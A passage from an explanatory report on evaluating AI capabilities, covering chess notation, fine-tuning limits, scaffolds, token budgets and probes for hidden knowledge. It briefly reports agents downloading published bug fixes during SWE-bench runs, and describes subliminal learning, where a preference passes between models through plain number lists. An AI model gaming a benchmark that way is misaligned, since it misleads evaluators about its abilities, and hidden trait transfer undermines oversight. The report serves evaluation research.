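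Notation still matters for some reasoning models. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin et al., 2025) tested models in chess games against an opponent that moved at random, where a score of 50 meant as many wins as losses. By default, a model had to request a drawing of the board made of chess symbols. OpenAI's o4-mini, at low effort, scored 73.3 with this drawing and 95.0 when FEN, a compact one-line code for a position, replaced it. Switching to FEN raised the score of xAI's Grok 3 Mini only from 61.7 to 63.3. Each score comes from 30 games, so Grok's gain could easily be luck, but o4-mini's probably isn't.

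The same experiment shows how much an interface can contribute to a bad result. The 29 models without special training in reasoning won fewer than 1% of their games on average, but their opponent checkmated them in only 3% of games. In 72%, the game ended because the model failed to give a valid command, so the low win rate doesn't show that the models played worse than random.

Not every poor result came from the commands. GPT-4o never lost a game because of them, yet it drew 90% of its games against an opponent with no plan. This looks like a real weakness, although Kolasani and colleagues gave the models no record of earlier moves, and GPT-4o had played best for Dynomight when it could repeat the earlier moves.

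Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) also uses positions without a history. It has 100 positions in FEN, each with a single best move. In December 2025 the best model solved fewer than 40%. Five experienced human players each tried a sample of 20, and the two best solved 75%. Adding the history might not be a fair way to help the models, because Epoch AI created the positions from games whose first six moves were random, and Carlini's result suggests that such a history could make a model play worse.

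Different chess tests can give the same model very different ratings. *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan, 2026) includes a summary, written by Claude, of the ChessBench benchmark, which rates Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1149. The Lichess-based leaderboard rates it at 2037 or 2178, depending on effort. The two scales may not match, so the form of the test may not explain the whole gap. Some testers now separate the forms. In April 2026, *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) listed one chess leaderboard for "Continuation" and another for "Reasoning".

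### Fine-tuning in one format

An evaluator who worries about the wording of a prompt can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the task. Since the model gets to practise in the format, the evaluator might expect the format to stop affecting the result, and may conclude that a model that still fails lacks the skill.

In *Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Chapman (2024) tested this reasoning with gpt-3.5-turbo. Some prompts gave the game so far as a single block of moves. Others split it into messages, with each of the opponent's moves as a user message and each of the model's own as a reply. The model had to choose a move at a random point in the game.

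Before fine-tuning, small changes to the prompt's wording had large effects. Among the prompts that nearly always produced something that looked like a chess move, the best led to illegal moves about 5% of the time and the worst more than 25%. Repeating the task at the end of the prompt helped. Adding examples of the output format hurt, which seems to contradict Dynomight's result, but Dynomight's examples included the earlier moves of a game, while Chapman's were three isolated moves, one in faulty notation.

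Chapman then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each prompt, using the same chess data. The effect of wording largely disappeared, and the five copies trained on single blocks chose very similar moves. The copies trained on messages still made more illegal moves than those trained on blocks. No copy matched gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which made illegal moves at most about 0.25% of the time without any fine-tuning. The quality of the legal moves differed less clearly.

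A score after fine-tuning in one format is therefore still a lower bound. To treat it as close to the model's best, an evaluator has to assume that no other simple format would do much better. In chess, people could guess the better format because the internet is full of game records. Chapman points out that the best format is much less obvious for unfamiliar tasks, such as tests of whether a model could copy itself to new computers.

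Missing a skill that shows only in unusual formats matters most when many people have access to the model. As an invented example, suppose 5% of the formats people might try would reveal some skill, and everyone chooses independently. An evaluator who fine-tunes in three formats has about a 14% chance of finding the skill. If fifty other people each try one format, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. A careful evaluator could therefore miss a skill that the public soon finds.

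Readers of Chapman's post objected that its title claimed too much. Chapman may have used too few examples or run each fine-tuning only once, and OpenAI's service may adjust only a small part of the model. GPT-3.5's training data also probably included an enormous amount of chess in one notation, so chess could be a special case. These are good reasons to doubt that the format would still matter after thorough fine-tuning. But an evaluator's own fine-tuning run may have the same faults, so a failed run still doesn't show that the model lacks the skill.

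Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives other ordinary reasons why such a run may fail. Fine-tuning might need more examples than the evaluator has. And if the examples come from people, they may train the model to imitate human methods when it would do better with a method no person would use. (Fine-tuning can also teach a new skill, so a success needs its own scrutiny.)

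### Skills that no question asks for

Testers know to look for chess skill, but some abilities have no obvious question that would test for them. In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla, the model from Lampinen's grammar experiments, to compress photographs and recorded speech, although it was trained mainly on text.

Any model that predicts data well can also compress it. Arithmetic coding uses about −log₂ *p* bits to store a symbol that the model gave probability *p*. A symbol with a probability of one half takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 256 takes eight. The receiver runs the same model to get the same predictions and uses them to recover the data.

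Delétang and colleagues cut the images and speech recordings into short pieces and converted them into characters that Chinchilla could process. Chinchilla reduced the images to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for PNG, a standard image format. It reduced the recordings to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for FLAC, a standard audio format.

Asking Chinchilla to compress a photograph wouldn't reveal this ability, because it appears only in the model's probabilities. The result doesn't show that Chinchilla could recognise what was in the pictures. Neighbouring points in a photograph tend to have similar brightness, and a model can exploit that pattern after seeing a little of the image. The method is also impractical for saving space, because at two bytes per parameter the model takes up about 140 gigabytes, far more than the data it compressed.

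In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can pass on a preference through lists of numbers. They instructed a model to love owls and had it continue number sequences. They then removed any output that wasn't a plain list of numbers and fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on the rest. The second copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Numbers from a model without the instruction had no such effect.

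The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different origins. It also didn't appear when the researchers put the numbers in a model's prompt instead of training the model on them. So the lists don't seem to contain a message about owls that any capable reader could decode. Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation: if two models start from the same parameters, a small training step that makes one imitate the other's output also moves its parameters towards the other's, whatever the output is about.

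This is better described as a property of two related models and a training process than as a skill, since neither model has to solve a task. Still, a test of the first model's answers alone would have shown only competent lists of numbers.

### Ciphers and strange programming languages

Tests with ciphers show that when a model fails in an unfamiliar notation, the notation is not always the cause.

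*ICL Ciphers*, from 2025, measures whether models can learn a code from examples in the prompt. The researchers replaced some of the words in ordinary classification tasks with unrelated ones. In one version, each replaced word always had the same substitute, so a reader could in principle work out the code. In the other, the substitutions were inconsistent and couldn't be reversed. The second version is a good control because the text looked equally strange in both. Models did only modestly better with the reversible code, so they evidently worked out just part of it.

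*CipherBank*, also from 2025, asked models to decrypt text encrypted with nine methods. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the models tested, solved about 45% of the problems, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 solved about 41%. Some of these failures may have the same cause as those on scrambled alphabets. Many ciphers change individual letters, while a model's tokens often contain several. But for anyone who wants a model to decrypt text, handling individual letters is part of the skill.

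Models can often read a cipher they cannot reason in.

The same programming task can also be written in a common language or an obscure one. *EsoLang-Bench*, from 2026, tests models in languages that people invented mostly as jokes or puzzles. One of them, Brainfuck, has only eight commands, each a single character. Another, Whitespace, uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks. Models that scored 85–95% on ordinary programming tests scored between 0 and 11% on comparable problems in these languages.

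This is strong evidence that the models' programming skill depended on familiar languages, but weaker evidence that they couldn't reason about programs, because the obscure languages also make the work harder. A Python programmer can multiply two numbers with one symbol, but a Brainfuck programmer has to build multiplication out of loops that add one at a time. Human programmers would also do worse in these languages, even with a manual, and a fair comparison would measure how much worse.

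An evaluator could separate understanding a problem from writing in an unfamiliar language by asking for a Python solution first and then a translation. If the Python program works and the translation doesn't, the model understood the problem but couldn't express the answer in the new language. Scores on *EsoLang-Bench* also improved when an interpreter ran the models' code and returned feedback, so part of the failure came from writing in an unfamiliar language without seeing what the code did.

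## What can a model do with tools and more computation that a plain test misses?

A model that has to answer at once can't look anything up, run a calculation or go back over a mistake. Most commercial AI products put the model inside a scaffold, which lets it use tools and keep working, sometimes for hours. A test without a scaffold can therefore miss skills that customers already use. Even a test with a scaffold can miss skills if it stops too early.

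### How a scaffold works

The model only writes text, and the scaffold acts on some of it. Most scaffolds repeat the same loop:

1. The scaffold sends the model a prompt with the task, a list of tools and the format for requesting each one.
2. The model writes its next step, which may include a tool call, such as a search query or a few lines of code.
3. The scaffold runs the tool and adds the output to the record so far.
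4. The model receives the longer record and writes another step.
5. The loop ends when the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on tokens, steps or time.

Suppose a model is asked how many days passed between the openings of two obscure bridges. To answer at once, it must have memorised both dates and subtract them correctly. With a scaffold, it can search for each date and write a line of code to subtract them. If the search returns a different bridge of the same name, the model can detect the error and search again. It no longer needs to have memorised the dates, but it still has to choose what to search for and judge the results.

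Code helps because it lets a model calculate an answer exactly instead of predicting its digits. Webb and colleagues made a similar argument about counting letters in analogies. Notes help on long tasks because a model's context window limits how much text it can take in at once. When the record of a task outgrows the window, some scaffolds stop, while others have the model summarise the earlier steps and continue from the summary, which is called compaction.

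Scaffolds range from simple to elaborate. METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, describes several (METR, 2026). In ReAct, the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before every action, several others propose actions, more copies rate the proposals, and the scaffold carries out the best-rated one. Commercial coding products such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code use a simple loop with much longer instructions, and Claude Code can also start helper agents.

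### How much does the choice of scaffold matter?

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Their deliberately simple scaffold gave the model two ways to run code and a file editor, and stopped after 50 messages or 2 million tokens. The model solved about 33% of the problems. The best public result with the same model was 62.2%, which suggests that tools and computation matter a great deal.

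However, the second scaffold differed from the first in several ways. The best public scaffolds typically used more computation and included prompts written for this benchmark, with separate stages for finding the bug and writing tests. So a reasonable first attempt can underestimate a model by 29 points, but we can't tell which of these differences caused the gap.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran a more controlled comparison and published the hypotheses before collecting the data. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that may require searching the web, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace tested five models in three scaffolds on 53 questions from the easiest level and 86 from the next, running each question three times. One scaffold was ReAct, and another divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, all played by the same model. In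 the third, the model wrote a complete plan without using tools and then carried it out.

The choice of scaffold made the largest difference for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions. It answered 56% correctly with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. The table shows the gap between each model's best and worst scaffold, in percentage points.

| Model | Level 1, faulty runs removed | Level 2, faulty runs removed | Level 2, faulty runs counted as wrong |
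|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. With the faulty runs removed, this was true of the three Claude models on the easier questions. On the harder ones, Opus, the strongest of the three, depended on the scaffold most when those runs were removed, but less than Haiku when they were counted as wrong. GPT-5.5 depended little on the scaffold either way. Starace also predicted that planning first would help on questions with attached files, but it did not.

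The two Level 2 columns differ because of a software fault. Anthropic's service sometimes returned an error code that Starace's software couldn't read, which ended the run. This happened mainly in the two more elaborate scaffolds. The fault was unrelated to the models' ability, so there is a good case for removing those runs. But the fault may have occurred mostly on questions that relied on awkward web pages, in which case removing the runs would leave those two scaffolds with easier questions than ReAct had. The true gap for Opus may well be between 14 and 28 points.

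Caution is also warranted because only 5,907 of the 6,255 planned runs finished, and half of the combinations of model, scaffold and level were incomplete. To save money, Starace also turned off the models' reasoning mode, contrary to the original plan. People who give these models hard questions would usually leave it on, and reasoning might do some of the planning that the elaborate scaffolds impose.

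The ReAct scaffold also had a web browser where the other two scaffolds had a search tool, and it had no text editor. The other two had identical tools, and in Starace's statistical analysis they helped Opus by almost the same amount. It is therefore hard to say how much of the gap comes from how the work was organised and how much from the tools.

More recent work on coding finds much smaller differences. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, point out that scores vary somewhat even between identical runs, so they compared changing the scaffold with rerunning the same one. They tested seven models, up to Claude Opus 5.5, in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold and rerunning the same one each altered the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median.

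On a larger set of tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models. METR got a similar result when it compared its general scaffolds with the companies' products. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code did no better than ReAct, and with GPT-5, Codex may have done slightly worse than Triframe.

Liu and Han did find exceptions. Qwen3.8-27B solved 70% of the larger set in OpenCode, compared with 78% and 79% in the other two scaffolds. Its responses sometimes hit a length limit, and OpenCode didn't let it continue. But OpenCode was the best scaffold for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, so a general ranking of scaffolds could not have predicted both results. DeepSeek solved 27 of the 45 hard tasks in both OpenCode runs, against 21 and 20 in mini-SWE-agent.

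Small samples can exaggerate the effect of changing a model's scaffold. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing one scaffold setting moved GPT-4o's score on a customer-service test by 27 points. That was a difference of 4 tasks out of 15, and repeating the same set-up could move the score by 13 points. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimates that, across many benchmarks, the range between models was about five times the range between scaffolds.

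These findings are compatible because giving a model a competent scaffold, with suitable tools and enough computation, can make a very large difference, while choosing between competent scaffolds usually makes a small one, at least in coding. But the exceptions are large enough to put a model's score below a threshold it can reach, so a tester who gets a low score has good reason to try a second scaffold before accepting it.

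### Scaffolds that models build

People designed the scaffolds above, but a model can also design one. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, had strong models write scaffolds for weaker models, without retraining the weaker models. The tasks came from four benchmarks about what characters in a story believe or want. The strong model saw 195 questions with answers and could revise its scaffold any number of times before submitting it for a test on all 3,900 questions.

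GPT-5.4-mini scored 49% when Qian and colleagues asked it the questions without a scaffold. Across 57 runs in which different builders wrote scaffolds for it, it averaged 76%, and every run beat 49%. The best scaffold, written by GPT-5.5, raised its score to 91%. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 62% without a scaffold. GPT-5.4-mini also improved to an average of 68% when it wrote its own scaffolds, so part of the gain didn't require a stronger model.

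The successful scaffolds identified which benchmark a question came from, forced the answer into the right format and, where possible, had ordinary code do part of the reasoning. Most of the improvement came from these changes rather than from making GPT-5.4-mini reason for longer. On the BigToM benchmark, GPT-5.4-mini started at 50%, which is chance for two-answer questions. GPT-5.5's scaffolds scored 100% because the questions follow a pattern that a few rules can capture.

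Both GPT-5.4-mini and the stronger Gemini-3.5-flash started at chance on BigToM, although Gemini-3.5-flash scored 98% on another of the benchmarks. The low starting scores may therefore have had more to do with the prompt or the wording of the questions than with the models' grasp of beliefs, so it would be odd to say that these rules revealed a hidden understanding of beliefs in GPT-5.4-mini.

Scaffolds helped Gemini-3.5-flash less overall, raising its average from 76% to 87%. On one benchmark where it already did well, they lowered its score from 82% to 77%. A scaffold can also hide a skill, for instance by making a capable model follow a worse procedure than its own.

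### How performance rises with the budget

Some differences between scaffolds are differences in speed. Terminal-Bench is a set of tasks that an agent does through a computer's command line, each with a time limit. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues found in *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) that GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher on it in Codex than in a plainer scaffold called Terminus-2. When they multiplied the time limits by 32, most of the gap closed. For GPT-5.4 mini, a 30-point gap shrank to 5.

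More than half of all failed attempts under the normal limits had run out of time. Buchanan and colleagues also found faults in 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks. On five of these, the scoring program had often rejected correct solutions. After repairs, the success rate on each of the five rose from at most 15% to over 50%.

Time limits depend on how fast a company's computers happen to be, so many evaluators limit tokens instead. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has studied these limits in detail. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the institute argues that evaluators should describe an agent's performance with a capability curve, which plots its score against the computation it was allowed to use. For tasks that an agent either solves or doesn't, the curve is

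*S*(*t*) = (number of attempts that succeed within *t* tokens) / (total number of attempts).

If the curve is still rising when the test ends, the final score is a lower bound. If it has flattened, more tokens in the same set-up probably won't help much, though a different set-up might.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, by AISI researchers McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), provides the fullest evidence. They gave six models far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks, using a ReAct-style scaffold with compaction. Each model could submit many answers per attempt, and the researchers counted its best one. The table shows the average gain when the token budget increased from the top of the usual range to the largest they tried.

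| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

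The gains on the first two benchmarks varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems. The usual token budgets for software tasks were already large, so the small gains there don't show that tokens are unimportant. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software tasks by about 25%.

On HealthBench, by contrast, every model levelled off within the usual budget, even though that budget is tiny. This may be because the models had no tools for this test and no way to check a medical answer, whereas an agent that writes code can run the code to see whether it works. McFadyen and colleagues mention other possible explanations, including a lack of medical knowledge, an automatic grader that can't recognise further improvement, and a scaffold that doesn't suit the task.

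AISI found some of its clearest gains in its own cybersecurity tasks. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which it wrote with the security company Irregular, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have reported that the models couldn't do them.

Six of AISI's tasks in this set would take an expert more than eight hours. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 always solved five of them but not the sixth. Without the cap, it solved the sixth on every attempt.

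An attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60. Almost anyone who wants to use the model could afford that, so a lower score at 2.5 million tokens can easily be a false negative.

The number of tokens needed for further gains does rise quickly after that. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of points to the success rate. Suppose each doubling adds 5 points. Going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens is a little over four doublings and adds about 22 points. Adding another 22 would take a billion tokens per attempt. The curve must eventually flatten because the success rate can't exceed 100%, but we can't tell from the score alone where that will happen.

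Raising the cap isn't always enough, because agents sometimes stop before they reach it. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a post by joelbkr of METR, gives the example of PostTrainBench, in which agents have ten hours to improve a small language model. Some models stopped after two to four hours on average, although longer runs tended to score higher.

### A fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first

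AISI also found that tasks that take people longer tend to need more tokens, so a cap tends to lower scores more on longer tasks. In an invented example, an agent can solve every task if it has enough tokens. Over five attempts at a task that takes a person *h* hours, it needs 0.5*h*, 0.7*h*, *h*, 1.4*h* and 2*h* million tokens.

| Time a person needs | Tokens the agent needs | Solved with 2.5 million | Solved with 10 million | Solved with 50 million |
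|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.5–2 million | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 hours | 1–4 million | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 hours | 2–8 million | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 hours | 4–16 million | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| 16 hours | 8–32 million | 0% | 20% | 100% |

In the 2.5-million column, the agent appears unreliable on tasks that take a human more than an hour or two, entirely because the tester stopped it. Someone who saw only that column would think the agent was less able to solve difficult problems.

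The cap also changes the agent's time horizon, a popular measure of progress. An 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an agent completes 80% of the time. It is not how long the agent can work, since agents are usually much faster than people (METR, 2026). In the example, the 80% horizon is between one and two hours with the smallest budget, between four and eight hours with the middle one, and more than 16 hours with the largest.

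AISI saw the same kind of shift with real models. For frontier models, the estimated 80% horizon on its cybersecurity tasks rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. Apparent progress over the previous year was also about 60% faster at the larger budget, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. For example, if horizons doubled every four months at the smaller budget, they would double every two and a half months at the larger one.

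The 14-hour figure is uncertain, though. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours, so the figure is an extrapolation, and some task lengths are experts' guesses instead of measured times. AISI keeps using the 2.5-million cap to compare models over time, partly because without it, the best models solve too many tasks for AISI to calculate a horizon. This is a sensible way to track a trend, but it doesn't measure the most a model can do.

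AISI appears to have calculated the 2-hour horizon by counting any success after 2.5 million tokens as a failure, instead of running each model again with a smaller limit. In a review of capability measures, METR (2026) notes that these methods can give different results, because an agent told it has little time may choose a quicker strategy. Running the models with a 2.5-million-token limit might therefore have produced a somewhat longer horizon, though METR says the size of this effect is unclear.

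If the number of tokens a task needs is proportional to *h*^*b*, where *h* is the time the task takes a human, AISI puts *b* between about 0.7 and 1.0. With *b* = 1, a task twice as long needs twice as many tokens. But AISI also says that a one-minute task needs thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions, which is inconsistent with that range. An hour is 60 times as long as a minute, so even with *b* = 1 the number of tokens should rise by a factor of 60, not about a thousand. AISI describes the detailed analysis as forthcoming, and until it appears neither set of figures is a safe basis for choosing a token budget.

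*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) estimates *b* at 0.64 for GPT-5.4 on mathematical puzzles. But it included only puzzles the model solved at least half the time, and AISI's estimate uses only successful attempts. Both leave out tasks that would have needed more tokens than the model had, so they may understate how many tokens long tasks need.

The horizon results give a rough check. If *b* were 1 and the agent failed only because it ran out of tokens, a budget 20 times as large would let it do tasks 20 times as long. AISI's horizon estimate rose only sevenfold. Either long tasks need more tokens than that formula suggests, or models also fail them for reasons a bigger budget doesn't fix.

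### One long attempt or several short ones

An evaluator with 10 million tokens can use them all on one attempt or divide them among ten. A long attempt lets the agent build on its earlier work and correct mistakes. Separate attempts help when an agent tends to commit early to a bad idea. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, ten attempts have about a 65% chance of at least one success.

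McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with several short ones, using the same total number of tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average success rate was 42% for one long attempt and 61% for ten short ones. On SWE-Bench Pro, splitting the tokens raised the rate only from 67% to 70%, probably because each software task needs a lot of work before an attempt can succeed. Newer models generally gained less from splitting the tokens, and on FrontierMath three of them did better with one long attempt.

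*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that in very long attempts, after the first few compactions, agents improved no faster than they would have by making independent new attempts, and often more slowly. Each compaction summarizes earlier work and may lose details that the agent needs later. An agent that levels off in one long attempt may therefore do better in several fresh ones.

A success among ten attempts is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt succeeded. That is easy for code with good tests, but not for medical advice. On HealthBench, counting the best of ten attempts raised the share of good answers from 50% to 78%, even though longer attempts hardly helped. But the researchers used their scoring system to pick the best answer, and a patient choosing among ten answers wouldn't have that system.

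The same question arises when an agent submits several answers in a row. In half of their runs, McFadyen and colleagues told the agent whether each answer was right. In the other half, they told it only that the answer had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra submissions added 25 points with feedback and 9 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 16 points with feedback and 13 without it.

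Feedback lets a model drop a wrong answer and try another. This is realistic in programming, where tests can provide the feedback, but much less so for exam questions, because a person who could tell whether an answer was right would seldom need to ask. Scoring was generous even in the runs without feedback, because a run counted as a success if any submission was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. AISI's cybersecurity results also come from runs in which the model learned when it had succeeded.

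### Does the skill belong to the model or the system?

A model with a search engine and a calculator can do more than the model alone, but someone might object that the model is unchanged and has shown no new skill. Whether tool use counts as the model's own skill is partly a matter of definition, since a carpenter's skill also needs tools. But sometimes it clearly matters which part of the system produced the result.

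In Liu and Han's early runs, agents had web access, and in 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts they downloaded the published fix for the bug they were meant to repair. Those systems could produce a working repair, but the result is almost no evidence of whether they could repair bugs that nobody has fixed yet. Liu and Han discarded the runs and cut off web access.

Putting a different model in the same kind of scaffold can show what the model contributes. Qian and colleagues' data allow only a rough version of this test, because the builders wrote separate scaffolds for each model. On BigToM, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 89% with scaffolds and Gemini-3.5-flash 92%, so the scaffolds seem to account for most of the performance. On another benchmark, MuMA-ToM, the two scored 71% and 96%, so the model still mattered a great deal.

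Which of the two matters depends on the decision. A hospital considering an AI product should test the whole product, with the tools and budget it will have in use. Knowing that another scaffold would do better helps the hospital only if it can buy that scaffold. A researcher testing whether a new training method worked should compare models in the same scaffold with the same budgets, and preferably repeat the comparison in other scaffolds.

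Evaluation is hardest for a developer that plans to publish a model's weights, because other people will be able to put the model in any scaffold they like, including ones that don't exist yet or that a stronger model will write. The relevant capability is the most that any of these people could realistically get the model to do. That can rise after release without any change to the model, as scaffolds improve and tokens get cheaper. A company that offers the model only through its own service has more control because it can limit what customers spend and withdraw access later.

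Regulators who set rules by the amount of computation used to train a model would miss any smaller model that could match a larger one by running for longer. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that a developer who uses a tenth of the training computation needs about 25 times as much computation at run time to compensate. This substitution has limits, because performance eventually levels off and models with more training score higher at any given run-time budget. Training computation therefore still helps predict what a system can do, but a rule based on it alone will miss some systems built around smaller models.

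Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* explains why an agent's success with a huge budget often shouldn't be dismissed as brute force. People also need more hours for bigger jobs. If an agent's costs stay at the same fraction of a person's as tasks get longer, the extra tokens go toward the extra work. It is different when an agent spends more and more for a slightly higher chance of success on the same task, though the success still counts for anyone willing to pay for it.

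## Can a model hold knowledge or skill that its answers never show?

A larger token budget helps only if the model eventually writes something useful. But a model may compute information that never reaches its output. Researchers look for it in the numbers inside the model, and in some experiments they could tell right answers from wrong ones better with those numbers than with the output.

### Reading a model's internal state

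A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, often thousands long, and passes the list through a stack of layers that each change it. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations, and the list at any one layer is a hidden state. The model computes the next token's probabilities from the last layer, so information in an earlier layer can disappear before it affects the answer.

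A linear probe is a small classifier that tries to read this information. If a hidden state consists of the numbers *h*₁ to *h*ₙ, the probe computes

*w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + ... + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*

and converts the result into a probability. To build a probe for correctness, researchers run the model on answers they have already marked right or wrong and record the hidden states. They adjust the weights *w* and the constant *b* until the probe separates the two groups, then test it on new questions. The language model itself doesn't change.

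If the probe works on new questions, the hidden states contain information related to correctness. That doesn't prove the model uses the information, and the probe may have learned part of the answer from its own training examples.

### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured a model's knowledge of a question by how well it ranks possible answers. They paired every correct answer with every wrong one and used some method to give each answer a score. Then

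*K* = (number of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (total number of pairs).

An external scorer may use only the model's output probabilities, while an internal scorer may also use the model's hidden states. By one definition, a model has hidden knowledge if an internal scorer has a clearly higher average *K* than every external one.

One of their questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. These are the scores from Google's Gemma 2 9B for two correct and three wrong answers, leaving out a fourth wrong answer for brevity:

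| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" when asked to check it | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |

There are six pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. When answers are scored by the model's probability of writing them, "Volvo" scores higher than "BMW Group" and "BMW engines", but "Volvo Buses" scores higher than none of the wrong answers, so *K* = 2/6. Asking the model to check each answer gives *K* = 3/6, because "Volvo Buses" scores higher than two wrong answers, "Volvo" scores higher than one, and a tie doesn't count. The probe scores both correct answers higher than all the wrong ones, so *K* = 1.

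The probe gave even "Volvo Buses" a score below one half, so using it for yes-or-no verdicts would have meant rejecting every answer. *K* depends only on how the answers are ranked, and "Volvo" scored only slightly higher than "BMW Group".

Gekhman and colleagues tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, used another model to grade them, and added the correct answer from their dataset if it wasn't among the samples. They trained the probe on a separate set of about 2,000 questions.

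The probe beat all three external scorers for every model and type of question. On average, its *K* was 40% higher than the best external scorer's, but the gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. These differences are relative, so a rise from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40%.

In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced it in 1,000 attempts. The figure falls to 7.2% after excluding questions where the model gave the correct answer in other words. The models never answered correctly on 56% of the questions, so the probe ranked the correct answer first in about one in eight of those. Some of these cases could be luck, but a random ranking would do as well only if each question had about seven distinct wrong answers, and 1,000 attempts at a hard question probably produce many more.

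Using the probe to choose answers improved accuracy only slightly. When the models gave their most likely answer, 21.2% of answers were right on average. When the researchers used the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples, 23.7% of the chosen answers were right, a relative gain of 12%. Choosing the sample with the highest output probability already gave 22.3%. Gemma, which had the largest gap between internal and external knowledge, gained only one percentage point from the probe.

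### How much of this knowledge is really hidden?

The definition requires the probe to beat every external scorer, but nobody can test them all. A critic can therefore argue that the knowledge was in the output and researchers missed it.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found a clear case of this. They gave models a list of premises and asked whether a conclusion followed, YES or NO. Half the conclusions were valid, and the other half each contained one change that made them invalid. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered YES all 1,200 times, but its score for YES exceeded its score for NO by a wider margin when the conclusion was valid. It never answered NO because the margin was always above zero.

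Villuri and colleagues moved that threshold using a single number fitted on other problems. The ranking scores in the table use the same scale as Hou and colleagues' confidence scores, from 0.5 (no information) to 1 (a perfect ranking).

| | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Correct after moving the threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
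| Ranking by YES and NO scores | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Ranking by probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

Most of the small model's apparent lack of knowledge came from the threshold, and putting four worked examples in the prompt helped about as much as moving the threshold. The probe's remaining advantage shrank from 0.076 to 0.008 as model size increased. The largest model gave fewer correct answers than the middle one partly because 113 of its replies contained neither YES nor NO.

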